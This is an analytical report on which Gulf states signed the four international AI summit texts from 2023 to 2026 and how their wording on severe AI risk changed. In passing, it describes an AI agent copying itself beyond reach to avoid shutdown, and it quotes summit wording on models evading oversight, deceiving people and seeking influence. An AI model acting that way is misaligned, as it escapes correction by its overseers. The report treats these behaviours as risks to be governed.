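# What the Gulf states signed, said and did at the international AI safety summits, 2023–2026

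## The summits, the Gulf states and how to judge a government's position

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence, each of which ended with a joint text. The first, in Britain, was a small meeting about the dangers of the most capable AI systems, while the fourth, in India, was a very large one about spreading AI's benefits. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) took part from the start. The lists of signatories make it look easier than it is to tell whether they and their Gulf neighbours wanted these texts to name severe risks, merely tolerated this or worked against it.

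### Four summits, three themes

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Organisers capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) describes the declaration's purpose as a "shared understanding" of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. Britain had also just announced the first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models.

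South Korea had agreed at Bletchley to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months. This became the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, whose outputs are easy to mix up. On the first day, leaders issued the Seoul Declaration, which had only 11 signatories by CSIS's count, including the EU. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a separate Seoul Ministerial Statement. AI developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises to publish how they will identify and limit severe risks. This includes setting risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

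France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final statement. Trust in AI was one of five topics, alongside public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. CSIS interpreted the summit's new name as a turn from safety towards "AI adoption", and noted that days later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

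India's AI Impact Summit ran in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The summit's declaration has seven pillars, including skills, access to AI resources, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

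The participants changed as much as the subject did. Twenty-eight governments chosen by the host can agree on wording about catastrophic risk more easily than ninety can. CSIS made roughly this point about the Paris summit, where the size of the meeting made consensus much harder. Milder wording on severe risk from one summit to the next is therefore not, by itself, evidence that any particular government wanted it milder.

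### The Gulf states and who speaks for them

The Gulf states are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the six monarchies that make up the Gulf Cooperation Council.

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government body, speaks for Saudi Arabia on AI. Its president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, discussed ethical policies for AI with the head of UNESCO in Geneva in July 2026, during the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026).

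The UAE usually sends Omar Al Olama, its minister of state for AI, who is also responsible for the digital economy and remote work. He attended the same Geneva dialogue on behalf of the country's president, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة.. عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي*, 2026). But other people hold much of the power over AI in the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company that leads the country's largest computing project. Al Olama's speeches are therefore good evidence of the UAE's public position, but weaker evidence of what the people negotiating for chips want.

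In the other four states, AI is mostly the responsibility of communications ministries and digital-government agencies, and there is much less record of their involvement in the summits.

The Gulf governments' views on frontier AI matter mostly because they are paying for a lot of it. In Saudi Arabia the main vehicle is Humain, a company launched in May 2025 with backing from the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It offers an Arabic-language model called Allam and is developing data centres that could reach several gigawatts (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*, 2026). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The oil company Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026). Humain is also seeking billions from outside investors and preparing a share listing (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data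 center expansion*, 2026).

The Emirati project is bigger and further along. G42 and American partners are building a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, has been under construction since 2025. In return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. These details come from a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which mainly reports that the single campus will now probably become a network of sites, some of them underground. Iranian strikes in March 2026 had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. G42 told Reuters that work was going ahead as planned. Stan (2026) reported in *UAE minister* that Al Olama, speaking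 in San Francisco that September, called data centres "more important than bridges".

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that whoever develops the most powerful AI systems has a "particular responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. For most of the 28 countries, this responsibility fell on other countries' companies, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE hoped to have companies of their own to which it would apply.

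### What counts as language about severe risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest flagship model behind a leading chatbot. The term no longer covers flagship models from 2023, and it doesn't cover a program that only reads licence plates, however well it works.

Frontier-risk language is wording that names severe harm from such models, including help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. For example, the Bletchley Declaration warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The New Delhi declaration's praise for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" doesn't count, because a government could sign it while thinking only of lesser harms, such as a chatbot leaking customer records.

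Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, engineers might try to shut down an AI agent that runs their company's servers, only to find that it has already copied itself to machines they can't reach. If someone gets a chatbot to help make a pathogen, that is misuse rather than loss of control, because the system is doing what a person wants. The UK government's account of Bletchley refers to both in the phrase "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control".

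### How a summit text gets written

The host writes and circulates a draft, governments send back comments, and the host revises it. Each government then decides whether to have its name on the list. "Signing" or "endorsing" usually means only agreeing to be listed, typically without a physical signature.

Most of this happens out of public view. The EU is a useful exception because its executive, the European Commission, needs the member governments' agreement before it can endorse anything in the Union's name, and requesting that agreement produces documents. The documents for the Paris summit begin on 19 November 2024, when the Commission gave notice that it intended to take part and endorse any resulting statements. On 2 December the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, authorised it to negotiate. The Commission took drafts to the Council's telecommunications working party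 on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and governments discussed them and sent written comments. On 4 February it submitted a final version, revised to reflect that feedback. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records these steps. The governments then voted in writing, and all of them had approved the endorsement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

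The Paris summit opened on 10 February, so the time to change its statement was January, in documents that most people never saw. By the time ministers spoke at the summit, it was too late to change much.

The timetable for New Delhi was tighter. The Commission gave notice only a month before the summit, in the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January 2026. Member governments had a revised draft by 10 February. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), still has "A", "B", "C" in place of the endorsing countries' names, and its wording matches what India later published apart from small corrections. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) shows that the EU's ambassadors cleared it on 18 February.

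The wording was settled before the list of signatories, which kept growing after the first news reports. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU, and the ministry's list has 90 countries. A country missing from an early news report may just have signed later.

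### What a signature commits a government to

Signing a summit declaration creates no legal obligations. The EU papers classify both the Paris and the New Delhi texts as non-binding instruments, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts are not binding either. No parliament has to ratify them and no court can enforce them. A government that signs and then does nothing has at most broken a promise, and often it has not done even that. Daily Sabah, for example, found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration.

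A signature does put a view on the record. A government that endorsed Bletchley will have trouble arguing later that catastrophic harm from AI is a fantasy, because critics at home and diplomats abroad can quote the text back at it, and the next host can use the old wording as a starting point. Governments act as though this matters a little. For example, Italy voted for the Paris statement but had a reservation entered in the Council's minutes, saying it would decide later whether to join a planned public-interest AI platform because there were "not enough details".

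### The test

For any government and any piece of frontier-risk language, four findings are possible.

| Finding | What the government did | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed for | Proposed the wording or argued for it | A proposed amendment, a negotiator's account, or a public statement from before the text closed |
| Accepted | Signed, with no visible effort | Its name on the official list, under a text that contains such wording |
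| Stayed out | Did not sign, reason unknown | Its absence from the final list, with no explanation on record |
| Resisted | Sought the wording's removal or objected to it | A stated or credibly reported objection to that wording in particular |

A signature doesn't show whether a government pushed for a statement or only accepted it, and the EU is the best example. The New Delhi list shows it only as "EU", at number 91. Its approval of the Paris statement involved three rounds of drafts, written comments from member governments and an Italian reservation, none of which a list of names would show. Even the Council's own papers don't record which member government asked for which change. A government that drafted the sentence on catastrophic harm would be listed in the same way as one whose minister first read it on the way to the summit. Gulf governments negotiate for themselves, without a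 Commission that has to ask their permission in writing, so there is less reason to expect a written record of their positions.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence of a government's position. The UK limited the Bletchley summit to about 30 countries, and Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar were not among them, so their absence from the declaration reflects the invitation list. The same problem applies to the Seoul Declaration, which had 11 signatories. Governments that could have signed may also decline for very different reasons. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris statement. The US reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, while a UK spokesperson told the Financial Times that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Without those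 explanations, the two refusals would look the same. Neither government was objecting to language about frontier risk, and the UK's complaint was closer to a request for more of it.

Speeches are also limited evidence of a government's position. In July 2026 Al Olama told the UN dialogue that access to technology and infrastructure must have priority, as Combs (2026) reported in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*. That is fairly good evidence of what the UAE cares about most, but it can't show what Emirati negotiators asked for in New Delhi five months earlier, if they asked for anything. Signing a text with no frontier-risk language isn't evidence that a government supports or opposes such language.

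When the evidence is inconclusive, the report has to use the weaker description, such as "accepted" rather than "pushed for", or "stayed out" rather than "resisted". This will sometimes understate what a government did if it argued in private. A government's interests are a poor substitute for evidence because they can support opposite conclusions about equally well. A state spending billions on data centres might be expected to dislike talk of catastrophe, but if it depends on Washington for its chips, it also has strong reason to look careful.

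## Which Gulf states signed which text

The UAE is on the official country list for every summit text except the Seoul leaders' declaration, which only ten countries and the EU agreed to. Saudi Arabia is on the same lists except the one for Paris. Oman endorsed only the New Delhi declaration. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar endorsed none of the texts.

| | Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) | Seoul Declaration, leaders (21 May 2024) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (22 May 2024) | Paris statement (Feb 2025) | New Delhi declaration (Feb 2026) |
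|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kuwait | No | No | No | No | No |
| Oman | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Qatar | No | No | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *All countries on the list* | 28 | 10 | 27 | 58 | 90 |

The bottom row leaves out the EU and other organisations. The Gulf Cooperation Council isn't on any of the lists, so no Gulf state is represented by a bloc's signature as EU members are.

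The Bletchley Declaration (AI Safety Summit, 2023) ends with a list of "the countries represented", 28 countries and the EU, rather than a list of signatories. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending agreed to the declaration on 1 November, so the list also shows which governments agreed to it.

The one exception is New Zealand, which joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year late. The British government added a line under the list. In theory, Kuwait or Qatar could have asked to do the same. But New Zealand had already agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and its late signature looks more like a way to complete its record than a sign that the declaration was open to any state.

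### Two texts at Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) was issued by leaders from ten countries and the EU. The countries are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, Singapore and South Korea. An annex, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists the same ten countries and the EU.

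A day later, all ten countries and 17 others, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement's opening sentence lists every country, and the list in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* matches it.

These texts are easy to confuse, partly because official websites mislabel them. Saudi Arabia attended the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. One Australian government page puts all three summit documents under the title "The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit", so a reader who knows that Saudi Arabia attended would reasonably conclude that it signed.

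No Gulf state is on the Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed to the ministers' text, which goes into far more detail about severe risks. A reader who checks only the Declaration could wrongly conclude that the Gulf states took no part in the summit. Their absence from the leaders' text doesn't set them apart, since India and Switzerland weren't on it either.

Seoul was also the first of these summits where a country attended but did not sign. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new to it.

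### The Paris list and its later additions

The French presidency, the Élysée, issued the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 11 February 2025. The UAE, number 55 on the list of signatories, is the only Gulf state included. The list numbers its countries from 1 to 58 but includes Estonia twice, as 15 and 16, so it names 57 countries. It also includes 15 other bodies, among them the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the French university Sciences Po.

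The Élysée then corrected the list. The version of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement on the Canadian prime minister's website lists Estonia only once and adds Cambodia, which makes the total of 58 states correct. The correction also removed all the non-state signatories except the EU and the African Union Commission. The French text, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has the same 60 entries. The UAE is again the only Gulf state.

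Saudi Arabia or any of the other four could have joined after that. On the day the statement came out, the Élysée said that more countries might still sign, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported. The total did go up, and a day later AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed a figure of 61 countries to the Élysée. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), dated 13 February, gives 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. That would mean three had joined since the corrected list. CSIS counted "61 countries and regional blocs", and if that total includes the blocs, only one had joined.

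Climate Action gives the total without the names, so a late Gulf signature is possible, but it seems unlikely. Saudi Arabia is a G20 member and was already one of the better-known spenders on AI, so it would probably have made news by signing a text that the United States and Britain had just refused to sign. The "No" in the table is based on two official lists, one of them corrected, and the remaining doubt concerns at most three unnamed countries.

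Paris also produced the clearest confusion between attending and signing. The UAE's state news agency, WAM, reported that the summit "brought together representatives from 61 countries", in Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), but 61 was the number of signatories. Australia attended with over 90 other countries, according to the Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, so at least 30 countries attended without signing. Saudi Arabia's absence from the list of signatories therefore doesn't show that it stayed away from the summit.

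### New Delhi, from 88 names to 92

India announced the AI Impact Summit declaration on Saturday 21 February 2026, initially with 86 countries and two international organisations (88 names), The National reported. India's embassy in Belgrade later posted a copy with 89 names, 87 of them countries. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 92. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala are on the ministry's list but not the embassy's, so they joined last.

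Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman are on both lists. The first announcement gave a total without a full set of names, so the 87th country, which joined between that announcement and the embassy's copy, could in principle have been Saudi Arabia or Oman. This doesn't affect which Gulf states signed. Two of the 92 names are organisations, so the often-repeated figure of "92 countries" is wrong.

Most of the conflicting figures for Paris and New Delhi are correct counts of different things.

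| Summit | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 57 | Different countries on the first list |
| Paris | 58 | The last country's number on the first list, and the true number of countries on the corrected one |
| Paris | 60 | The corrected list with the EU and the African Union Commission |
| Paris | 61 | Countries, in most reports from 12 February onwards |
| Paris | 63 | Those 61 countries with the EU and the African Union Commission |
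| Paris | 73 | Every numbered line on the first list, including the second Estonia |
| New Delhi | 86 or 88 | The first announcement, without or with the two organisations |
| New Delhi | 87 or 89 | The embassy's copy, without or with them |
| New Delhi | 90 or 92 | The ministry's list, without or with them |

### Why eight out of 24 is a misleading score

Not counting the leaders' text from Seoul, the six Gulf states could each have signed four texts. The UAE signed all four, Saudi Arabia signed three and Oman signed one. That is eight of 24 possible signatures, or a third, which may suggest that the region wasn't very interested.

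But some of the 24 signatures were not possible, because Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar were not at Bletchley and seem not to have been at Seoul either. The Australian Government counted Australia, 27 other countries and the EU at Seoul, which makes 28 countries. The 27 countries that agreed to the Ministerial Statement, plus China, also make 28. If both counts are right, no Gulf state attended Seoul other than those that agreed to the statement.

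Leaving those four states out of the Bletchley and Seoul columns reduces the 24 pairs to 16, of which eight are signatures. At these two smaller summits, the two Gulf governments present agreed to everything ministers were asked to agree to, giving four signatures out of four. At the two larger summits, the six Gulf states gave four signatures out of a possible 12, one in Paris and three in New Delhi.

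The six Gulf states account for four of a possible 12 signatures, with one state (17%) on the corrected Paris list and three (50%) on the New Delhi list. Of the 166 UN members outside the EU, 30 (18%) are on the Paris list and 63 (38%) are on the New Delhi list. This comparison excludes the EU's members because all 27 are on both lists and raise the average. The Gulf's shares are close to or above those of non-EU countries as a whole. A single signature moves the Gulf's share by 17 percentage points, so the differences mean little, but they give no sign that the Gulf states were reluctant to sign.

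On the test set out earlier, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar also count as having stayed out, with no evidence that they resisted anything. Their absence from the New Delhi declaration stands out among the six Gulf states, but not signing was normal for Arab governments. Only five of the Arab League's 22 members endorsed that declaration: Egypt, Morocco, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Three endorsed the Paris text, Djibouti, Morocco and the UAE.

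### The Saudi gap at Paris in proportion

Saudi Arabia agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the New Delhi text, but not to the Paris text. Of the gaps in the Gulf states' signatures, only this one looks as if it might be significant.

Of the 27 countries that agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 are on the corrected Paris list. The six that aren't are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Türkiye later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so Saudi Arabia's record on these three texts matches that of four other governments. Two of the four, the United Kingdom and the United States, explained their refusals to sign in Paris, and their reasons had little in common. It is unclear from the lists whether Saudi Arabia shared either government's reasons, had its own, or never replied.

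The gap looks even more ordinary across all 28 countries at Bletchley. Of these, 18 endorsed all three later texts that were open to more than the leaders' group, or 19 if New Zealand's late signature counts. The UAE is the only Arab state among the 18. Nine countries missed exactly one text: Brazil, China and Ireland at Seoul, Nigeria at New Delhi, and Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States at Paris. Only Türkiye missed two. Saudi Arabia endorsed three of the four texts, as did the United States, the United Kingdom and China, whose governments want quite different things from AI diplomacy.

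Governments also drop off these lists without anyone assuming their policy has changed. Seven signatories of the Paris statement are missing from the New Delhi list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. The Vatican's absence is not a good reason to think it now opposes sharing the benefits of AI with the poor.

Saudi Arabia's absence may deserve closer attention. The country has a dedicated AI authority whose job includes following this kind of process, and its neighbour the UAE signed. The Paris list also stayed open after the summit, so a missed deadline is a less convincing explanation. These are reasons to examine what the Saudi delegation did and said around the summit, but they aren't enough to conclude that Saudi Arabia resisted rather than just stayed out.

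Of the early texts, the Paris statement was also the least important to sign for its wording on severe risk. Four of the Gulf's eight signatures are on the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which both name severe harm from frontier AI, and two of those four are Saudi Arabia's. On severe risk, the Paris statement mostly refers back to the earlier summits, so by signing it the UAE added very little to what it and Saudi Arabia had already accepted.

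## How much each text says about severe AI risk

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 says the most about severe AI risk, and the New Delhi text does not mention it. Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed to both. The two early texts name particular disasters and assign responsibility for preventing them, while the two later texts do neither.

### Bletchley and the word "catastrophic"

The core of the AI Safety Summit declaration is one 181-word paragraph. The paragraph defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models and some narrow systems. It names deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as risks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it.

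The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI might worsen disinformation. They warned of catastrophic harm only after listing these concerns.

The text gave the developers of the most powerful systems the heaviest duty, which was to make those systems safe. Governments took on less demanding tasks: identifying the risks, building a shared scientific understanding of them, writing their own risk-based policies and supporting a research network on frontier AI safety.

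The Bletchley Declaration sets no deadline for these commitments. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in its central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". A government could therefore meet that promise by studying the risks and concluding that no action was appropriate yet.

### Seoul's plan for shared thresholds

Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were much more specific, describing two kinds of severe risk. One was that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was that a model could have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and changing itself without permission.

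"Propensity" is a more striking word than "capability" because it means something a model tends to do anyway, rather than something it can do if someone gets it to. Ministers from 27 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, therefore accepted that an AI system might evade human oversight without anyone telling it to. They also wrote of the need to prevent "misalignment", without qualifying it with the phrase "unintended issues".

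The statement's main practical idea is the risk threshold, which ministers wanted to set at the point where a model's risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". For example, governments might agree that a model crosses the threshold once it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Under that definition, testers would have to judge the model without its safeguards. A model over the threshold could in principle still go on sale if its safeguards were good enough. Ministers listed factors that an assessment might consider, such as a model's limitations, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and the larger system into which someone might build it.

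Governments also accepted two roles of their own. The first was to set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries. The second was to promote outside evaluations of potentially dangerous models that companies develop there. The second role requires a country to have a frontier developer, but the first applied to Saudi Arabia and the UAE even if Gulf companies never built a frontier model.

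The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics on the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit about nine months later. This is the closest any of the four texts comes to a deadline for action on severe risk, though missing it would not formally break a promise. The thresholds don't appear in the Paris statement. The ministers also looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety by the same date, and the scientists published it shortly before the summit.

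### Three sentences at Paris

The AI Action Summit statement has one paragraph on "Trust and Safety", which is 69 words long. Its first sentence makes trust and safety a condition for benefiting from AI. The signatories then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which probably refers to the developers' promises at Seoul. They also pledge to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

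The only risk the statement mentions is to information integrity. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it gives developers of frontier AI no special responsibility. Before the summit, *Leaked*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, pointed out that the draft contained neither the thresholds from Seoul nor a plan to develop them later. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

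On other subjects, some governments launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the statement includes observatories to study AI's effects on energy and jobs. Signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. Either could take up severe risk, but the signatories did not ask for that in the statement.

Praising the earlier summits does not seem to have committed a signatory to their warnings. Norway, for instance, endorsed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul Ministerial Statement. By signing at Paris, it agreed that those meetings had been useful for cooperation on AI safety, which is a much weaker claim than that AI might cause a catastrophe.

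### New Delhi's "Secure and Trusted AI"

The corresponding part of the AI Impact Summit declaration is slightly longer, at 102 words in two paragraphs, but contains less. Signatories call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for public trust and economic benefit. They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation.

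The second paragraph welcomes a "voluntary and non-binding" Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices, along with its "voluntary guidance note". These paragraphs mention no harms and require nobody to prevent any. The Commons is the only concrete item, and it had not launched publicly when the advisory firm DGA Group wrote *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026).

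DGA Group found that people at side events in New Delhi discussed weapons, cyber operations and loss of control a good deal, but that political and industry leaders mostly left them out of their public discussions. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, describes the declaration as cautious on safety risks and then immediately lists misinformation and surveillance. A reader could easily assume that the declaration mentions those two risks, but it mentions neither.

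### Counting the words

The counts below exclude headings, footnotes and the lists of signatories at the end of the texts. Lengths are rounded to the nearest five words, and "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 1,770 | 795 | 890 |
| "frontier" | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
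| "risk" | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "severe" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

All eight uses of "severe" are in four paragraphs of the statement ministers agreed at Seoul. Those paragraphs cover severe risk or the plan to define it, and make up about 520 of the statement's 1,770 words, or nearly 30%.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 15 references to "AI safety" for Bletchley, 6 for Paris and none for New Delhi. Counting "safe" and "safety" together gives the same figures. The collection's figure of 14 for Seoul is for the leaders' declaration, which no Gulf state signed, so it can't be used for the ministers' text.

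The direction is clear enough, but the numbers mislead in places, and one sentence from each text is enough to see how.

The count for "risk" in the Bletchley text includes one use from a sentence about the risks of AI in areas of daily life such as housing and transport, and one from a later sentence about "unintended issues of control". It gives the two equal weight, although only the later sentence is about people losing control of a powerful system.

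The Seoul total is a little too high for the opposite reason. It includes two uses of "safety" and one of "risk" from a sentence in which ministers praised AI's potential for "strengthening social safety nets" and "ensuring safety from various risks including disasters and accidents".

Half of the uses of "safety" in the Paris statement are in the sentence commending Bletchley and Seoul, and one of those is part of the name "AI Safety Summit". That sentence describes what earlier meetings achieved and makes no new commitments.

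The zeros for New Delhi miss one sentence that looks like a weaker reworking of a line from Bletchley. At Bletchley, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" "especially urgent". The New Delhi signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Governments can read "security aspects" as including biological weapons or as covering only lesser problems such as stolen passwords.

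The 2026 New Delhi text repeatedly uses the word "voluntary", as the last row of the table shows. The Bletchley and Seoul texts never use it, but they are no more binding.

### What changed between the drafts

Leaked and official drafts exist for three of the four texts. The earliest is a British draft for Bletchley dated 16 October 2023, which Bloomberg reporters saw. Britain had circulated it to those attending and wanted to settle the wording by 25 October, according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023).

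| Draft of 16 October 2023 | Declaration of 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
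| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The final declaration kept the draft's word "catastrophic" but dropped "dangerous", which occurs several times in the parts of the draft that Milligan and Deutsch quote. A more significant omission was the draft's description of AI systems seeking influence for themselves, which the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2023) had quoted on 19 October, nearly two weeks before the summit.

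The Seoul text repeated the idea in stronger terms, referring to models that deceive people and copy themselves. If the Saudi or Emirati government had asked Britain to tone down the Bletchley passage, it had changed its mind or at least stopped objecting by May 2024.

The safety paragraph in the Paris text shrank before the summit opened. An early draft included a promise of "clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments", but the final text included only a note that the commitments existed. It also left out the draft's mention of the network of AI safety institutes. Hersey (2025) reports both changes in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex.

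The draft that Transformer published in full, dated 30 January 2025, no longer contained the promise of monitoring. Its "Trust and Safety" paragraph is identical to the one governments endorsed on 11 February. Other parts of the text were still changing. The EU's copy of the AI Action Summit statement, dated 7 February, has a sentence about "mapping" existing areas of AI governance, while the January draft and the final text instead have a sentence taking note of discussions in other forums.

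*Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) described less ambitious language on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance as well as safety. This makes it harder to attribute the weaker safety wording to governments that objected to safety in particular. Some of the weakening may have been the ordinary result of asking dozens of governments to agree on everything.

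The New Delhi drafts are the least eventful. Apart from the signatories' names, the declaration that India published on 21 February differs from the draft of 10 February 2026 in the files of the Council of the EU only in these ways:

- A blank for the number of countries disappeared from the opening.
- "Centered" became "centred", "complimentarily" became "complementarity" and "work to fostering" became "work to foster".
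- One sentence gained a comma.
- The heading above the list of names now mentioned international organisations.

The "Secure and Trusted AI" paragraphs are identical, including the odd phrase "the AI's lifecycle". The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), the version that EU governments received three days later, still contains the word "complimentarily".

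All the real bargaining therefore took place before 10 February, and the draft of that date is already labelled "revised". The delay at the end of the summit was to collect signatures. The Indian government told reporters that it had held the declaration back for a day to get as many as possible, according to Khaleej Times. On Friday 20 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "huge consensus" and more than 70 signatories but wouldn't give details of the text, as Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported. He hoped to get more than 80.

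Singh and colleagues report that an Indian-led working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" had proposed an "AI Safety Commons". By the time of the surviving draft, "Secure" had replaced "Safe", and the Commons was labelled "Trusted" instead of "Safety". DGA Group attributes the renaming to the negotiations and thinks outside pressure softened parts of the declaration, but it gives no source for this and doesn't identify who applied the pressure.

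### Why Britain and the United States refused at Paris

The best evidence about who wanted what should come from Britain and the United States, which refused to sign at Paris, but even this is patchy. Britain at least gave reasons, which concerned global governance and national security. A spokesperson said the government otherwise "agreed with much of the leader's declaration", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Britain also signed other agreements at the summit, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity.

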